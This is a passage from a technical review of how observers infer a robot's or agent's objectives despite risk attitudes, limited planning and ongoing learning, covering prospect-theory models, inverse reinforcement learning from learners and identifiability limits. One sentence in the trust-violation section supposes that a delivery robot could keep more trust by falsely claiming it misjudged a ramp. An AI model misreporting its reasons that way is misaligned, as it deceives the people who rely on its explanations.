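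The two models fitted equally well at 95%, when stopping was the better choice. At 5%, the prospect-theory model fitted much better, because noisy rationality cannot represent a systematic mistake. Participants picked the better option in 93% of the trials where expected rewards were far apart. Kwon and colleagues conclude that attitudes to risk matter most when expected rewards are close, as they are for routes A and B.

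In a second task, a person and a robot arm stacked cups into a tower. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 but collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. Most of the 50 people who answered an online survey preferred the stable tower. Ten others then built towers with the real arm and chose the stable one in 75% of trials. When the arm used the noisy-rationality model, it predicted that they would build the unstable tower and often reached for the cup they wanted. With the prospect-theory model, the arm got in their way less and the person and arm finished sooner.

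The prospect-theory model has six adjustable parameters, including β, which is the noisy model's only parameter. Kwon and colleagues warn that the extra parameters can overfit by capturing chance patterns in a small data set, though both models learned from the same amount of data. In the online cup study, the researchers also measured accuracy on the same choices they had used for fitting, which favours the more flexible model. Tversky and Kahneman's own parameter values overweight the 20% chance of winning 105 points and would have predicted the wrong tower, so the theory matched the cup builders only after the researchers refitted its parameters. The trials with the real arm are better evidence that the fitted model is useful, but they involved few people and a single kind of choice.

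Tung and colleagues found the same trade-off with simulated users who compared a robot's possible movements among pedestrians. When the users followed prospect theory, a learner that modelled it recovered their rewards better than one that assumed they cared only about average reward. The simpler learner probably treated caution as a difference in what the users valued. When the users did care only about average reward, the simpler learner did better, because the other learner's extra parameters made learning less efficient.

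In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, Smith and Zhang (2025) let a simulated agent infer its partner's attitude to risk while the two worked together. This agent coordinated better than one that assumed its partner was rational. A related experiment in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) needed human participants with known attitudes to risk. To make people act cautiously, the researchers told them that a large penalty was likely. This changed participants' beliefs about the task, so their caution may not have reflected risk aversion.

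### When caution looks like capability

In *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) asked whether people can judge a robot's attitude to risk separately from its ability. They recruited 400 people online to supervise a simulated drone. They told half that a robot chose where the drone flew, and the other half that another human player did. The same software made the choices in both groups.

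Each participant supervised one of four types of drone. High-capability drones succeeded 100% of the time in clear weather, 83% in rain and 66% in thunderstorms. Low-capability drones succeeded 66% of the time in clear weather and never in rain or thunderstorms. The software chose locations using an exponential utility function, with λ = −0.2 for risk-taking drones and 0.8 for cautious ones.

The participants began with five rounds of a search task. In each round, the drone could fly to one of two locations that differed in weather and number of targets. Participants said which location they preferred and predicted the drone's choice and whether it would succeed. They then let the drone decide or gave up points to control it themselves. After seeing the result, they rated the drone's capability, its risk-taking and their trust in it. They went on to a mapping task, which needed the same capability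 but involved no difference in risk, and a fire-fighting task, which involved risk but needed a new capability. They did not see the results of either task.

On a scale from 0 to 1, people in the robot group gave high-capability drones an average capability rating of 0.52 and low-capability drones 0.29. They rated risk-taking at 0.66 for risk-taking drones and 0.42 for cautious ones. The ratings carried over more to some new tasks than to others, depending on the trait. Capability ratings changed slightly less between searching and mapping (0.14) than between searching and fire-fighting (0.17), whereas risk ratings changed less between searching and fire-fighting (0.16) than between searching and mapping (0.22).

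At the end, participants chose which of the four types they had supervised. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the table below, the rows show the true type and the columns show the participants' answers.

| Told it was a robot | Capable, risk-taking | Capable, cautious | Less capable, risk-taking | Less capable, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, risk-taking | 65% | 20% | 15% | 0% |
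| Capable, cautious | 25% | 57.5% | 7.5% | 10% |
| Less capable, risk-taking | 12.5% | 7.5% | 70% | 10% |
| Less capable, cautious | 10% | 22.5% | 15% | 52.5% |

| Told it was a human | Capable, risk-taking | Capable, cautious | Less capable, risk-taking | Less capable, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, risk-taking | 75% | 15% | 10% | 0% |
| Capable, cautious | 17.5% | 72.5% | 5% | 5% |
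| Less capable, risk-taking | 27.5% | 2.5% | 65% | 5% |
| Less capable, cautious | 10% | 52.5% | 12.5% | 25% |

People often mistook a cautious, low-capability drone for a cautious, capable one. In the robot group, 22.5% did so. In the human group, 52.5% did, and only 25% gave the right answer. The opposite mistake was much rarer, at 10% in the robot group and 5% in the human group.

A cautious drone picks easy jobs, so its successes are weak evidence of what it can do. If a low-capability drone flew in clear weather all five times, it would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least four times. Xie and colleagues add that participants saw only one type of drone and had nothing to compare it with. The delivery robot creates the same problem when it keeps to route B, because its record would be perfect whether it could climb the ramp 90% of the time or never.

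Ratings of the drone's capability and risk-taking both helped to predict whether people in the robot group let it decide. A rise of 0.23 in rated capability, the average gap between the two capability levels, was associated with about 24% higher odds of delegating. The effect of rated risk-taking depended on which location the participant preferred. A rise of 0.24, again the average gap, cut the odds by about 35% among people who preferred the safer location and raised them by about 69% among those who preferred the riskier one. This may be partly because people had less reason to pay for control if they expected the drone to go where they wanted. Ratings of overall trust predicted delegation better when combined with ratings of capability and risk-taking.

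People who thought they were working with a human reported more trust than the robot group, saw the other player's decisions as more like their own, and rated the drone as more risk-taking. The two groups did not differ significantly in their capability ratings or their decisions to delegate.

### Explaining a risk that went wrong

A robot can state its attitude to risk, but people may dislike what it says. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), participants followed a virtual human or robot partner through a simulated military mission. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly chosen the fastest route despite the danger.

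Admitting an error restored participants' belief in the partner's ability, goodwill and integrity, whereas explaining the choice restored only their belief in its ability. The results were the same for human and robot partners. A delivery robot that falls on the ramp might therefore lose more trust by truthfully explaining that it accepted a 10% risk than by claiming to have misjudged the slope.

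A robot's movement conveys hesitation more clearly than its cause. In *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026), 54 of 55 people judged a robot that backed away more often to be more hesitant. A delivery robot that backs away from the ramp may also look hesitant, but its movement alone won't show whether it dislikes the risk or doubts its ability to climb.

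## A robot that is still learning

The models so far describe a robot whose limits stay the same from one trip to the next. A learning robot changes with experience, so a single set of parameters can't describe both its first trip and its hundredth. A simple model of a learner has three quantities: its current value estimates, a learning rate and an exploration rate. The learning rate, η, sets how far each new result moves an estimate:

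new estimate = old estimate + η × (reward just received − old estimate)

If η is 1/n on the nth attempt, the estimate is the plain average of all results so far. A fixed η gives more weight to recent results, which helps if the ramp or the motors change. The exploration rate, ε, is the share of trips on which the robot deliberately takes a route it currently rates as worse.

Suppose the delivery robot has tried the ramp three times and failed once. Its rewards were 30, 30 and −10, so it values the ramp at their average, 16.7. This is equivalent to estimating its chance of success at 0.67. It values route B at 24, so it takes B. A robot with a true success rate of 0.9 has a 24% chance of failing exactly once in three climbs.

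The learning rate can also cause the mistake. Suppose the robot already values route A correctly at 26 and then fails a climb. At η = 0.1, its estimate drops to 22.4 and it switches to B, whereas at η = 0.02 the estimate drops only to 25.3 and it stays with A. With any fixed learning rate above about 0.06, one failure is enough to make the robot switch from the better route.

### Ignorance and exploration

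A robot that never explores can't recover from bad luck, because trips by route B provide no evidence about the ramp. Suppose it starts with the ramp, keeps a plain average and always takes the route with the higher estimate. If any of its first six climbs fails, which has a 47% chance, it will switch to B permanently.

With ε = 0.1, the robot that failed once in three climbs tries the ramp again on one trip in ten. Four successes in a row would raise its estimate to 24.3 and make it choose route A again. It would take about 40 trips on average to make four climbs, and the chance that all four succeed is 66%. The robot estimates that its first exploratory climb is worth 7.3 less than taking B, but it is actually worth 2 more. Once the robot's estimates are accurate, exploring means taking B, which loses 2 per trip, so designers often reduce ε as the robot gains experience.

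A robot that takes route B may be making an error of ignorance, because it wrongly rates B as better, or it may be exploring deliberately, checking B even though it rates A as better. More practice on the ramp would correct the wrong rating but would not remedy deliberate exploration. Exploration may not be an error, since a trip that loses 2 today can be part of the best policy over the robot's working life.

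An observer can't tell ignorance from exploration after one trip, but they leave different patterns over time. Ignorance produces long runs of B that end when new evidence arrives, while exploration produces scattered trips. An observer who fits a single β, the rationality coefficient in the Boltzmann rule, loses this information. If the robot takes B on 36 of its first 40 trips and on 6 of the next 60, the fitted β is 0.16, which implies a 42% chance of B on every trip. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that the Boltzmann rule could represent exploration if β grew without limit over time. But even a growing β can't explain why the robot took B on most of its first 40 trips, unless its value estimates were also wrong.

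### Inferring the objective from the direction of change

Inverse reinforcement learning normally assumes that the agent already performs close to its best, so an observer using it on those first 40 trips would conclude that the robot prefers route B. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) proposed using the change in behaviour instead. The observer watches the learner's policy change in stages, assumes that each stage earns more than the last under the learner's own reward function, and looks for a reward function that explains the changes. The learner's mistakes can be useful evidence, because the observer sees what the learner comes to avoid as well as what it does.

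The observer also has to assume something about how the learner improves. Jacq and colleagues assume "soft policy improvement". The learner works out the value of each action on the assumption that it will follow its current policy afterwards, with a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Its next policy is the Boltzmann rule applied to those values:

P₂(a | s) is proportional to exp(β × Q₁(s, a))

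The researchers proved that an observer who knows two successive policies, β, the discount factor γ and the dynamics of the task can run this backwards:

inferred reward(s, a) = (1/β) × [ ln P₂(a | s) + γ × average over s′ of D(s′) ]

D(s′) measures how much the learner's choices in the next state s′ differ between the two policies. The inferred reward may differ from the true one by a "shaping" term, which in effect adds reward when the robot enters a state and subtracts it when the robot leaves. This term doesn't change which policy is best.

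The choice between routes A and B is a single decision, so the second term drops out and the inferred gap between the routes is ln(P(A)/P(B))/β. With β = 0.5 and an estimate of 16.7 for route A, the robot takes B on 97.5% of trips. The observer therefore infers that B is worth 7.3 more than A, which reflects the robot's current estimates rather than the rewards it actually earns. The theorem assumes that the learner evaluates its current policy correctly, which this robot does not yet do, so the observer mistakes the error in its estimates for part of its objective. She would infer the gap more accurately from later policies, which are based on more climbs.

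Jacq and colleagues first tested the formula in a small grid world. They gave the observer a random policy, which scored −19.7, and the same policy after one soft improvement, which scored 0.72. An agent trained on the inferred reward scored 5.68, the best possible result.

In practice, an observer sees only states and actions, so the researchers also developed an algorithm that needs nothing else. It fits a policy to each batch of behaviour and starts with a reward that favours imitating the latest batch. It then adjusts the reward to explain all the changes between batches, allowing a different shaping term for each change. The researchers tested the algorithm on four kinds of learner in the grid world. The observer outscored three of them, including one whose policies were random mixtures of the uniform policy and the best policy. It scored slightly lower than the fourth, which used a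 standard algorithm called Q-learning (3.65 against 3.99), but both scores varied between runs by more than this difference.

The algorithm also worked on three of four simulated robot bodies. On a scale where 0 is the learner's first observed policy and 1 is its last, the observer scored 1.54 with a reaching arm, 1.40 with a two-legged runner and 1.53 with a four-legged walker. These scores are less impressive because the researchers stopped the learners early, which left room for the observer to beat them. With a one-legged hopper, the observer scored −0.99. The hopper often fell over early in training, and Jacq and colleagues suspect that the observer wrongly inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding.

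### Learners that follow a gradient

A learner's policy can get worse, as the delivery robot's does when it switches to route B after an unlucky fall. This violates Jacq and colleagues' assumption that the learner always improves. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) assumes only that the learner adjusts its policy parameters along the gradient, the direction that raises its expected reward fastest. A step in that direction can still lower the expected reward, for example if it is too large.

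They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The observer then looks for the weights w that best explain each step:

change in policy parameters = η × (w₁ × G₁ + w₂ × G₂ + …)

G₁ is the rate at which the expected total of the first feature changes with the policy parameters, and the other G terms are the same rates for the other features. If the observer knows the policy parameters, the learning rates and these rates of change, it can find the weights by ordinary least squares, as when fitting a line to points.

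For the delivery robot, take deliveries and battery cost as the features. Moving from route B to route A lowers the chance of delivery by 0.1 and the cost by 6. Suppose the observer sees the robot shift towards A at a speed that implies a gain of 2 per trip:

−0.1 × w(delivery) − 6 × w(cost) = 2

The true weights, 40 and −1, satisfy this equation. So do 0 and −1/3, which would describe a robot that wants only to save its battery. Watching more steps of the same learning process gives her the same equation again. If she also watches the robot learn about a steeper ramp that it climbs 60% of the time, with the same costs, she gets a second equation:

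−0.4 × w(delivery) − 6 × w(cost) = −10

Only 40 and −1 satisfy both. If she doesn't know the learning rate η, she can recover only the ratio between the weights, because doubling every weight and halving η gives the same predicted changes. The method also works only while the robot's policy can still improve, since the gradient is zero once the policy is optimal.

When the policy parameters and learning rates are unknown, Ramponi and colleagues estimate the parameters from the recorded actions, then alternate between estimating the learning rates and the reward weights. They compared their gradient-based method with Jacq and colleagues' method in a grid world with five kinds of terrain and four learning algorithms. Their method recovered the reward weights in every case, even when the learner didn't explicitly follow a gradient. Jacq and colleagues' method failed with the gradient-following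 learner and needed data from more learning steps with two of the others.

The gradient-based method also found a useful reward for the hopper, where the older method had failed, but part of this advantage may come from the features. Ramponi and colleagues gave their observer a short list of relevant features, such as how far the hopper had moved and how much effort it used, while the older method had to learn its reward with a neural network.

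*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) represents the reward with a neural network, so it does not need a list of features. The method uses only the learner's trajectories, meaning its recorded sequences of states and actions. One trajectory gives little information about a policy that will soon change, so the method groups consecutive trajectories into bundles and fits one policy to each. Larger bundles contain more data but mix policies that differ more. The method then searches for rewards that explain the changes from one bundle to the next.

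They tested it on a seven-by-seven grid with 5,000 trajectories in bundles of 15. A policy trained on the inferred reward earned an average of 57.8, about the same as the 57.5 for one trained on the true reward. The first 750 trajectories were enough to show the rough shape of the reward. The estimates were least certain for squares that the learner rarely visited. When the observer's model of the policy had twice as many hidden units as the learner's, the average fell to 46.9. The observer must also know the learning rate, which is easier for the robot's engineer than for a bystander.

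### What an observer can learn in principle

These methods rely on detailed assumptions about how the learner updates its policy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what an observer can infer under weaker assumptions. The observer sees the learner's actions but not its rewards, and each action always earns the same reward in a given state. The delivery example fits this setting if route A earns exactly 26 every time.

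The first type of learner is "no-regret". Regret is the total reward that the best policy would have earned minus what the learner earned. For the delivery robot, each trip by route B adds 2. A no-regret learner's average regret per step shrinks towards zero as it gains experience. A robot stuck on route B is not a no-regret learner, because it loses 2 on every trip. Neither is a robot that keeps exploring at a constant rate of 10%.

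An observer can work out a no-regret learner's best action by predicting that the learner will repeat its last action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is only one state, her total regret from following this prediction is at most 1 more than the learner's. With several states, she predicts the learner's last action in each state, and her total regret exceeds the learner's by at most the number of states.

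The observer can't, in general, recover the full reward function. The proof uses a learner that takes the same action at every step. This learner has no regret if its chosen action earns 1 and all the others earn 0, or if all actions earn the same. Its behaviour is identical in both cases, so no method can always tell them apart. Similarly, a robot that always takes route A might value B at 24 or at −100. Ramponi and colleagues can recover more because they assume a particular update rule, so each update gives information about the rewards.

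The second type of learner follows the Boltzmann rule with a fixed β, using value estimates that converge to the true values. The observer counts how often the learner has taken each action and works back to the values that would produce those frequencies. She needs to know β. She also needs to fix the sum of the rewards, because adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the action probabilities. The paper proves that her average error then shrinks towards zero, provided the learner keeps trying every action often enough.

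Early mistakes distort this estimate for a long time. Suppose the delivery robot takes B on its first 20 trips and then settles into taking A on 73% of trips, as it would with accurate estimates and β = 0.5. The observer would estimate the gap between the routes at about 0.7 after 100 trips in total, and at 1.85, close to the true 2, after 1,000.

The proven error bound gets worse as the learner's rarest action becomes rarer, because the observer learns how bad an action is from how often the learner still takes it. The paper conjectures that a better method exists. For a task with one state and n actions, the total error in this method's predicted choice probabilities over T steps would grow no faster than β × √(n × T), however rare the rarest action is. A second conjecture makes a similar claim for tasks with many states. Proving these conjectures would also give a guarantee for identifying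 the best action. The paper also leaves open whether the results carry over to random rewards, such as those on the ramp, and how to model a learner that never reaches accurate estimates.

### What people infer when they watch a robot learn

People who watch a robot learn don't do these calculations. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, studied what they infer instead. In the first of two studies, nine people watched videos of a simulated character learning to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. They said aloud what they thought was happening. The researchers sorted their comments into four themes:

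- **Goals:** what the learner is trying to achieve.
- **Knowledge:** what it knows or remembers about its surroundings.
- **Decision making:** how it chooses its moves.
- **Learning mechanisms:** how experience changes it.

Decision making came up most often, with 50 mentions. Some participants thought the learner's moves followed a system, such as one step down and one right, then two down and one right. Hilpert and colleagues warn that people may see deliberate strategy where there is none.

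Participants also inferred goals that were not in the reward function, such as reaching the exit "as safely as possible". Similarly, a supervisor who sees the delivery robot avoid the ramp after a fall may conclude that it values safety, when it has only lowered its estimate of route A.

The second study tested the four themes on 34 people recruited online. They watched a simulated cleaning robot learn to collect dirt without breaking vases, and a simulated arm learn to push a box of medication towards a patient. The two robots used different learning algorithms. Participants saw clips of each robot from early, middle and late in training, and answered a question about each theme after every clip. This gave 816 responses, which the researchers split into 1,105 separate statements.

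Participants followed the robots' overall progress well. They thought the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the arm learned faster later, which matched the robots' actual rewards. When explaining the early clips, some said a robot lacked knowledge or was trying to learn about its surroundings, but these comments had almost disappeared by the last clips. Participants rated all four themes as relevant at every stage, and the ratings tended to rise over time.

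Some participants again mentioned safety, this time as a goal of the arm, although its reward depended only on distance and successful delivery. Participants explicitly mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning in only eight cases, even though they had all read an introduction to it.

The second study is weaker evidence that people naturally think in these four themes, because the researchers asked about each one by name. The first study's question about what was going on in the agent's "brain" may have encouraged people to treat the learner as human. The results also don't show whether people can separate exploration from random error, because the researchers put comments about random movement, trial and error, and discovery into a single category, "undirected" decision making.

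### Showing people what a robot has learned

A robot can help people interpret its behaviour by showing what it has learned. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes implicit communication, in which people watch the robot's behaviour change, from explicit communication, in which the robot gives a separate signal. Implicit communication works better when the robot updates its behaviour after each correction. If it waits for a batch of corrections, its teacher may not know which one caused the change. A robot that learns efficiently also needs less teaching, so its teacher has fewer chances to see what it has learned.

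Habibian and colleagues compared the two approaches with 12 people who taught a robot arm to assemble a chair by physically guiding it. The arm's software trained several copies of its policy from different random starting points. Where the copies disagreed about the next move by more than a set amount, the software marked the robot as unsure. In one condition, participants saw only the arm's movements. In another, a screen also showed the arm's planned positions as spheres, green where the robot was sure and red where it was unsure. In the third, an augmented-reality headset showed those positions in the workspace, and an inflatable wristband squeezed when the robot neared a position it was unsure about.

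With movement alone, participants misjudged which chair leg the arm was working on in 35% of trials, and so corrected the wrong part of the task. They never made this mistake with either explicit display. The arm also learned more accurately with the screen than with movement alone, and most accurately with the headset and wristband. The study was small, and it always combined the headset with the wristband, so it can't show which of them helped.

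Later results on headsets are less favourable. In *Interactive Robot Programming for Surface Finishing via Task-Centric Mixed Reality Interfaces* (2025), participants taught a robot to sand a box and said whether they understood what it had learned and how. Interviews suggested that the headset's narrow field of view and constantly changing display made the information hard to take in. Interfaces that gave continuous feedback scored higher for understanding than one that gave feedback at intervals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

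A robot can also tell people what it doesn't know. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a user study in which a robot arm learns to carry a mug of coffee while keeping away from people and electronics. The study compares three ways for the arm to request a demonstration: asking without guidance, showing how it would currently move, or explaining which part of the task it doesn't understand. With the explanation, the teacher doesn't have to work out what the robot doesn't understand from its movements.

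Developers often follow learning through charts instead. In *MyoInteract* (2026), 12 workshop participants used reinforcement learning to train a simulated human body to perform tasks. They tracked its progress with success rates, the value of each part of the reward and similar measures, and several found videos an intuitive way to understand what the simulated body had learned. A success rate would be misleading for the delivery robot because it delivers every parcel once it has settled on route B. A display that also gave the number of times the robot had tried each route would show that its low estimate of the ramp is based on three climbs.

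## Telling the causes apart from behaviour

An analyst who fits only one parameter to the delivery robot's behaviour will attribute all its mistakes to that parameter. If the robot takes route B on every trip, she can explain this by a planning horizon below 6, a believed climbing rate below 0.85 or a risk-aversion coefficient above 0.022. To compare these causes, she has to include all three parameters in one model and see which combinations of values fit.

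Often several combinations fit equally well. Suppose she varies the value of the parcel and finds that the robot takes the ramp when the parcel is worth less than 30 and route B when it is worth more. The robot may believe that it climbs successfully only 80% of the time. Or it may know the true rate of 90% but have a stray penalty of 3 for using ramps in its objective. For a parcel worth R, route A's advantage over route B is:

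Robot that underestimates its climbing: (0.8R − 10) − (R − 16) = 6 − 0.2R

Robot with a ramp penalty: (0.9R − 10 − 3) − (R − 16) = 3 − 0.1R

The penalty always gives half the advantage that the underestimate gives, so both robots switch routes at a parcel value of 30. Their random errors don't reveal the difference either if the robot that underestimates its climbing has β = 0.5 and the one with the penalty has β = 1, because they then choose each route with the same probability at every parcel value. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that the analyst could not single out one set of parameter values from the available observations even with unlimited trips to study. She has to vary something other than the parcel's value. If she raises the cost of route B from 16 to 18 and offers a parcel worth 45, the robot that underestimates its climbing takes B and the one with the ramp penalty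 takes A.

### Fitting several limits together

Jarrett and colleagues call their method of fixing some parameters and inferring the rest inverse decision modelling. An analyst can use it to measure several limits at once against a standard, such as the objective that the agent is supposed to have. Their main example is an agent with limited capacity to process information, which maximises:

expected total reward − w₁ × decision complexity − w₂ × specification complexity − w₃ × recognition complexity

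Decision complexity measures how far the agent's choices depart from a default policy, such as clinical guidelines. Specification complexity measures how far the world model it acts on departs from a neutral reading of the evidence. Recognition complexity measures how surprising its changes of belief are compared with a default. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the penalty for each departure. Jarrett and colleagues use their reciprocals, which are easier to interpret, as measures of flexibility (1/w₁), optimism (1/w₂) and adaptivity (1/w₃).

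An agent with a flexibility of 0 follows its default policy whatever the consequences, and a very flexible agent picks the action it values most. If the default policy makes every action equally likely, flexibility is the same as β.

Optimism can be positive or negative. The agent gives each possible model of the world a weight of:

neutral probability × exp(optimism × value of the action if that model is true)

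Suppose the delivery robot's evidence supports climbing rates of 0.8 and 1 equally, and the true rate is their average, 0.9. Route A is worth 22 at the lower rate and 30 at the higher one. With an optimism of 0, the robot gives each rate a probability of 50%, values A at 26 and takes it. With an optimism of −0.5, it gives the lower rate a probability of 98% and takes B.

A very adaptive agent incurs almost no penalty for changing its beliefs. Experiments with simulated doctors showed that adaptivity affects how much evidence an agent gathers before it commits itself.

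Half of the simulated patients were ill. Each test cost 1 and was right 70% of the time. A correct diagnosis earned 10 and a wrong one cost 36. A doctor with neutral optimism and high adaptivity diagnosed illness after three positive tests in a row, when the probability of illness is 93%. An over-optimistic doctor and a doctor with low adaptivity both diagnosed it after two, when the probability is 84%. The over-optimistic doctor treated the tests as more informative than they were, while the doctor with low adaptivity read them correctly but settled for less certainty.

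From 1,000 simulated cases, the method could tell these two biases apart. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that both doctors were perfectly rational, could not. It inferred that the penalty for a wrong diagnosis was 2.7 times the reward for a correct one for the over-optimistic doctor, and 2.6 times for the other, when the true ratio was 3.6. An analyst with only these figures would conclude that both doctors cared too little about mistakes. The test favoured the new method, because the method's own model had generated the behaviour and the analyst knew the true rewards.

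Jarrett and colleagues also applied the method to records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, in which doctors decided every six months whether to order a brain scan. The researchers chose the scoring themselves, subtracting 1 for each scan and adding 2.5 for reaching more than 90% certainty. The doctors' fitted optimism was 0.26 for all patients together, but 0.0017 for patients with a genetic risk factor, 0.0011 for women and 0.0004 for patients over 75. They note that these differences match medical knowledge about who is at risk. But nobody knows how optimistic the doctors really were, and a different reward for certainty might have given different figures.

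The three measures don't cover a fixed look-ahead or learning from one trip to the next, so an analyst who suspects either would have to put a different planner into the framework. She may also want to infer the objective along with the limits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes how to estimate an agent's utility and the penalty it incurs for gathering information, for agents that decide when to stop searching or testing.

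### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal the objective

An analyst might hope to infer everything at once, with no fixed standard. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that she can't. They describe an agent by its objective and its planner, where the planner is whatever turns the objective into a policy and so contains all the agent's biases. For any behaviour and any objective, some planner connects the two. Their paper is about people, but the proof applies to any agent. If the delivery robot always takes route B, for example, all these explanations fit perfectly:

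- The robot has no preferences, and its planner outputs route B whatever its objective is.
- Its objective gives 1 for taking B and 0 for taking A, and it always picks the best action.
- Its objective gives −1 for taking B and 0 for taking A, and it always picks the worst action.

These explanations look contrived, but an analyst who prefers the simplest explanation that fits would probably still choose them. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the objective and the planner. Any explanation that fits must reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest one that only does that. The contrived explanations need little more than that program. A sensible explanation also has to specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were, which probably makes its program longer.

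An observer who looks for the simplest explanation can't even tell whether the robot wants to deliver parcels or to avoid delivering them. Suppose the robot wants to deliver parcels using little battery charge, and plans two steps ahead. A robot that wants failed deliveries and wasted charge would behave the same way if its planner reversed the sign of its objective before planning two steps ahead. The reversed goal and the reversed sign cancel out, and together they add almost nothing to the length of the program.

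Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the contrived explanations are among the simplest if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They also argued, but did not prove, that sensible explanations are longer. Part of their argument is that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what is rational. If so, an explanation that people would endorse contains information that is missing from the behaviour. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem.

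An assistant that can't identify a person's objective could serve that person very badly. Whatever the assistant does, some objective that fits the person's behaviour would make its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

### What extra assumptions can restore

The proof applies to an observer who assumes nothing about the planner except, perhaps, that the explanation is simple. Armstrong and Mindermann say such an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what the agent is likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

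Jarrett and colleagues reply that the assumptions can be much weaker than perfect rationality. An engineer who knows the delivery robot's reward function can use it as the fixed standard. This rules out the contrived objectives, but she still has to choose which kinds of planner to consider.

An observer can also look inside the robot. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and pays to see his cards when she holds a very strong hand. She may want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. These opposite objectives lead to the same action. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read its code to check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but would still be assuming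 that a variable labelled "cards" represents the cards.

Watching the agent in more environments helps more when the observer has settled on a type of planner. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it doesn't necessarily help if the planner is unknown, because a planner that ignores its objective could output the observed action in each one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that observations from environments with sufficiently different dynamics guarantee that what the observer learns will transfer to new environments, even if she can't identify the exact reward.

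An observer can also add a rule for choosing among the objectives that fit. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes algorithms that use prior assumptions or a margin. With a margin, the observer chooses an objective under which the observed behaviour is clearly better than the alternatives. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* repeats an earlier objection that real demonstrations contain errors and may not be the best behaviour. If the delivery robot takes B because of a false self-model, an observer who uses a margin will choose an objective under which B is clearly the better route.

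### When the assumptions are wrong

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which mistakes an observer can make about the planner and still infer the right objective, given unlimited data. If she assumes that the agent is perfectly optimal, that assumption must be exactly right. If she assumes Boltzmann rationality, she will still infer which policies are best as long as the agent takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes. But she will rank all the other policies correctly only if she is wrong about nothing except the value of β.

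For example, an observer who assumes β = 1 when the delivery robot's β is 0.5 will infer that A is better than B by 1 instead of 2, but she will still rank them correctly. If the robot takes B on 73% of trips because it underestimates its climbing ability, she will wrongly infer that B is better.

A third common model, maximum causal entropy, gives the agent a bonus for varying its choices. The ranking of all policies inferred with this model stays correct if the assumed size of the bonus is wrong, but any other mistake in the model can make it wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports this result.

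None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, where they measured the distance between two objectives on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0 meaning that both rank all policies in the same order. However small the mistake, an observer who uses any of these models cannot guarantee that the objective she infers is less than 0.5 from the true one. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate had expected a small mistake to have only a small effect.

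For example, suppose an analyst assumes that the delivery robot's climbing rate is 0.9 when it is really 0.91. She can take any objective that fits the robot's behaviour and add a bonus of 1,000 for each successful climb and a penalty of 9,000 for each failed one. At a rate of 0.9, the bonus and penalty cancel out on average, so the new objective fits just as well. At the real rate of 0.91, they raise the value of route A by 100.

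An engineer would dismiss this objective immediately because no part of the delivery task is worth thousands. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate objectives may avoid some of these problems, but the restriction must not exclude the true objective.

Small errors in measuring the behaviour can also matter, because opposite objectives can lead to almost the same policy. At β = 0.5, a robot for which A is better by 0.01 takes route B on 49.9% of trips, and one for which B is better by 0.01 takes it on 50.1%.

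These proofs describe the worst case and don't show how much harm a wrong model usually does. Chan, Critch and Dragan measured this with simulated agents in *Human irrationality*. They gave the agents various biases and calculated how much probability an observer would assign to an agent's true reward after watching it. In small random tasks and a driving task, observers who assumed Boltzmann rationality did far worse than those who knew the agent's bias. Some of the Boltzmann observers would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep their initial probabilities.

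In one example, a short-sighted agent went to the nearer of two rewards because the other lay beyond its planning horizon. An observer who assumed that the agent's errors were random concluded that the nearer reward couldn't be worth much less than the other.

The same thing can happen with a delivery robot that plans two steps ahead. Suppose an observer gives equal probability to the true objective, under which A is better by 2, and to one with a ramp penalty of 4, under which B is better by 2. If she assumes a fully informed robot with β = 0.5 and sees five trips by B, she will lower the probability of the true objective from 50% to 0.7%. An observer who wrongly assumes a horizon of 4 and no random errors will expect route B under both objectives, so the trips will leave her estimate at 50% and won't mislead her.

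Chan and colleagues also found that, in many cases, observers who knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength did better than those who assumed Boltzmann rationality. For short-sighted agents, even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness helped, such as a discount factor instead of a fixed look-ahead.

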